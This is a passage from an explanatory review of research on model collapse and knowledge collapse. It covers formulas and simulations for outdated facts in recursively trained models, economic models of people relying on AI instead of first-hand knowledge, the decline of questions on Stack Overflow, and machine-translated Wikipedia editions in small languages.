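Suppose f is 0.3 and s is 0.9. If nothing changes, the model ends up with 0.3/0.37, or about 81% of facts, although fresh data supply only 30% in each round. If a tenth of the facts change in each round, the share it has right falls to 0.3/0.433, or about 69%. Le's companion formula for outdated facts shows that the model still has an answer for 81% of the facts, but about one in seven of those answers (12% of all facts) was once true and is now false.

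Le tested this by giving each of the 2,000 fictional people from the earlier experiment a set chance of moving to another city between generations. The 30% fresh text in each round gave people's current cities. The table compares models that restarted from the pretrained weights with models that continued from the previous generation's, averaged over generations 6 to 10:

| Chance of moving per generation | Restarted: right | Restarted: stale | Continued: right | Continued: stale | Fresh text only: right |
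| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When facts changed faster, the models generally gave fewer correct answers and more outdated ones. At every rate of change, models that continued from earlier weights gave more correct answers than restarted models, but they also retained more outdated facts. Once a tenth of the people moved in each round, the continued models did worse than models trained only on fresh text.

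For the restarted models, Le estimated f and s from the runs in which nobody moved and used them to predict all the other runs. For people mentioned a few times in the text, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. The predictions failed for the most frequently mentioned people, whose cities the models rarely forgot, and the formula fit the continued models poorly. The formula therefore works well for facts that pass from model to model through text, but not for facts that stay in the weights.

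New subject matter did much less harm than changed facts. In Le's experiment with research abstracts, switching to later abstracts in each generation made little difference. New abstracts introduce new terms but rarely make old sentences false. Stale answers are a greater danger for facts with a single current value, such as who holds an office or a drug's recommended dose.

### How accurate a model stays when people can ask it

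So far the experimenter has set the amount of fresh text. In Le's next model, that amount depends on what people choose to do. Let a right answer be worth 1, and let c be the amount subtracted for the effort of finding it first-hand. Someone who does so is always right and gains 1 − c. Someone who asks the language model makes no such effort and is right with probability a, so their expected gain is a.

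If a is greater than 1 − c, asking pays better and more people do it. They write down what the model told them, the next model has less first-hand text to learn from, and its accuracy falls. If a drops below 1 − c, people go back to finding out, and accuracy recovers. The two choices balance when

a = 1 − c

If the effort of finding an answer first-hand equals 30% of the answer's value, the language model ends up right 70% of the time. Everybody then gains 70% of the answer's value, the same as before the model existed. In Le's simulation, people did better at first, while most were still writing from first-hand knowledge, but their average gain fell back to 70% as more relied on the model.

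Somebody still has to find things out, and the same model shows how many. If copying is perfect and a fraction F of the training text is first-hand, the next model's accuracy is (1 − u) × (F + (1 − F) × a). Setting a to 1 − c on both sides gives

F = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

With c at 0.3 and 5% of facts changing per generation, about 12% of the text must be first-hand. Imperfect copying also creates a need for first-hand text. If copies pass on only 90% of facts, 19% of the text must be first-hand even if no facts change. Text that models publish directly raises the share of people who must find out for themselves, because those people then write a smaller part of the total. With perfect copying, that share is about 18% if models write 30% of the training text and 31% if they write 60%.

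The result that nobody gains holds only if finding out takes everyone the same effort, but a pharmacist can check a dose far more easily than a patient can. When Le spread the effort evenly between 0 and 0.6 and had models write 30% of the text, people whose effort was below 0.19 kept finding out for themselves and the rest asked the model. The model's accuracy settled at 81%, and the average gain was 0.84 instead of 0.70. The people who gained were those for whom finding out took a lot of effort. More model-written text still lowered accuracy, to 76% when models wrote 60% of the text.

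Cheap checking offers a better escape. Suppose people can ask the model, check its answer at a cost v, and find out for themselves only if the answer is wrong. Le proved that this pays whenever v is below c(1 − c), which is 0.21 in the example. If enough people can check to sustain it, the model's accuracy and the average gain both settle at

1 − v / (1 − c)

With v at 0.05, that is about 93%. The balance is stable because some people stop checking when accuracy rises, and checking becomes worthwhile again when it falls. According to Le, Collins and colleagues also found that the paradox disappeared when people could override the AI in this way.

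All of these results about people come from theory and simulation, and Le has not tested them with trained models or real users. They also depend on people noticing when a model has become less reliable. Fluent wrong answers make this hard to notice, so in practice accuracy might fall well below 1 − c before people changed their habits. Checking is also easier in some subjects than in others. A programmer can run a suggested fix in seconds, but someone asking about the history of a small town may find only pages that repeat what a chatbot wrote.

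### Whether a decline corrects itself

In Le's model, a decline in accuracy leads people to return to finding things out first-hand. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, are more pessimistic because in their model a decline can lead people to do even less of this.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and knowing the symptoms is useless without understanding the disease. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a fault and posts an explanation. But they get almost none of the benefit of that contribution themselves, so they don't take it into account.

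The AI in this model gives advice on particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. When the advice is good, people put less effort into studying their own cases and contribute less to general knowledge. What is already known also goes out of date, so the shared stock shrinks. With less general knowledge to combine it with, studying one's own case becomes less rewarding, and people cut their effort again. This can continue until no general knowledge is left, even though the AI's advice on particular cases is as precise as ever.

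This collapse can happen only if people's effort is very sensitive to rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at eᵅ/α, and a society can get stuck without general knowledge only if α is below 1.25. Under their equations, a 1% fall in the reward for effort must then reduce effort by more than 4% when little knowledge is left. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the work, stresses that summaries often leave this condition out.

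If the condition holds and the AI's advice is precise enough, knowledge collapses no matter how much a society starts with. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that deliberately making the advice less precise could leave people better off in the long run. They also find that better sharing of human knowledge always helps. Their assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already wrong in some fields, and they mention its role in designing new proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, the worst outcome was a low level of knowledge instead of none.

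*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses a simulation to study rare knowledge. In each round, 25 simulated people could buy a sample from the full range of knowledge, buy an AI sample that left out everything far from the centre, or buy neither. The latest 100 samples made up public knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, public knowledge ended up 0.09 from the truth when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price.

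People in the simulation could see how much earlier samples had been worth. Neglected knowledge becomes more valuable, so the loss was smaller when people responded quickly. The loss kept growing only if each new generation took existing public knowledge to be the full range of knowledge. Otherwise, public knowledge lost its rare parts but then stayed stable.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study pairs of people who share the benefits of a joint task. Each can do their part by hand, use AI or do nothing. AI takes less effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it. In one of their examples, people who all work by hand gain 2.5 each. Once AI is available, half of them use it. Using AI and working by hand then bring equal gains, but the average gain falls to 2.25 because anyone whose partner uses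 AI gets poorer work.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that without intervention, AI use "will assuredly and profoundly reduce collective welfare". That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on how fast the AI gets worse. If its quality declined a fifth as fast in the same example, everybody would use it and the average gain would rise to 2.6. In the model, AI helps with tasks that nobody would do by hand, even if its quality declines quickly. Experiments in which developers keep their old training text give little reason to expect such a steep decline.

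How often a model learns from people may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study an AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data will reliably improve what people learn. Several AIs trained on local or specialised data do better than a single global one.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

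If people are asking models instead of each other, the effect should be easiest to see on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that became a common source of training data. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
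| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The decline began well before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year. At that pace, the site would still have received around 800,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. Hostile moderation is a poor explanation for such a sudden change, since users had complained about it for years. Falling activity may have caused some of the later decline, because users are less likely to get an answer on a quiet site.

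AI's share of the early decline is harder to establish. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6% relative to those sites in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Votes per post did not change, so the site was not simply losing its worst posts.

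Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, show that an existing trend can easily look like an effect of AI. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Machine-written posts did not hide a large fall in human-written ones, because their share rose only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities.

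They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found differences as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. In communities for idle curiosity, for example, posts fell by 18.3% after the release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. This is a good reason to doubt small effects measured over a few months, but it does not explain why Stack Overflow lost 92% of its questions in three years. The Reddit analysis also mainly covers ChatGPT's first months, when far fewer people used it.

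The questions people still ask on Stack Overflow are harder than before. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade the difficulty of questions about Python programming. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from common topics to unusual ones. The researchers found no such shift in topics between 2019 and 2022, which suggests that AI caused the later one.

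Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a shrinking total. The site received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If Python questions fell at the same rate, the number of advanced ones fell by nearly 90%.

Losing basic questions may do little harm, because the site often had answers to them already and models had learned those answers. Hard questions matter more, because people answering them work out things that nobody has yet written down. Programmers presumably still solve such problems, but many of the solutions may now stay in private chats. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research showing that newer users account for most of the lost activity, while experienced contributors have tended to stay.

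### Wikipedia and small languages

The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. PPC Land reports that visits by people fell by 8% over a year, while automated programs added more visits than were lost. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found less reading and writing of articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the same study as finding only limited effects on contributions. A fall in reading could still reduce contributions later, because people who never visit Wikipedia are unlikely to start editing it.

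Small languages were short of first-hand text before chatbots existed. Some Wikipedia editions have few fluent editors, and people who don't speak the language can fill them with machine translations. Volunteers working on four African languages told *MIT Technology Review* that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

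Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in such a language, so developers are likely to train translation software and chatbots on these mistakes. Text from other websites may not be much better. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) finds that machine translation produced most of the translated text on the web in less widely used languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be, probably because machines had made more of them.

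Le's formula shows why small languages are exposed. With s constant at 0.9, the share of facts a model keeps settles at 81% if fresh data supply 30% of them in each round, but at only 34% if fresh data supply 5%. The formula does not count new mistakes, so the real situation could be worse. The published accounts show how much machine translation these editions contain, but not how much worse it has made later models.

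Machine translation can also help a small language if fluent speakers correct it. Wikipedia's own translation tool, MinT, covers more than 70 languages that other services do not, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*. Twenty-seven of those languages have no Wikipedia yet, so their first articles could be machine translations published before there are regular editors to correct them.
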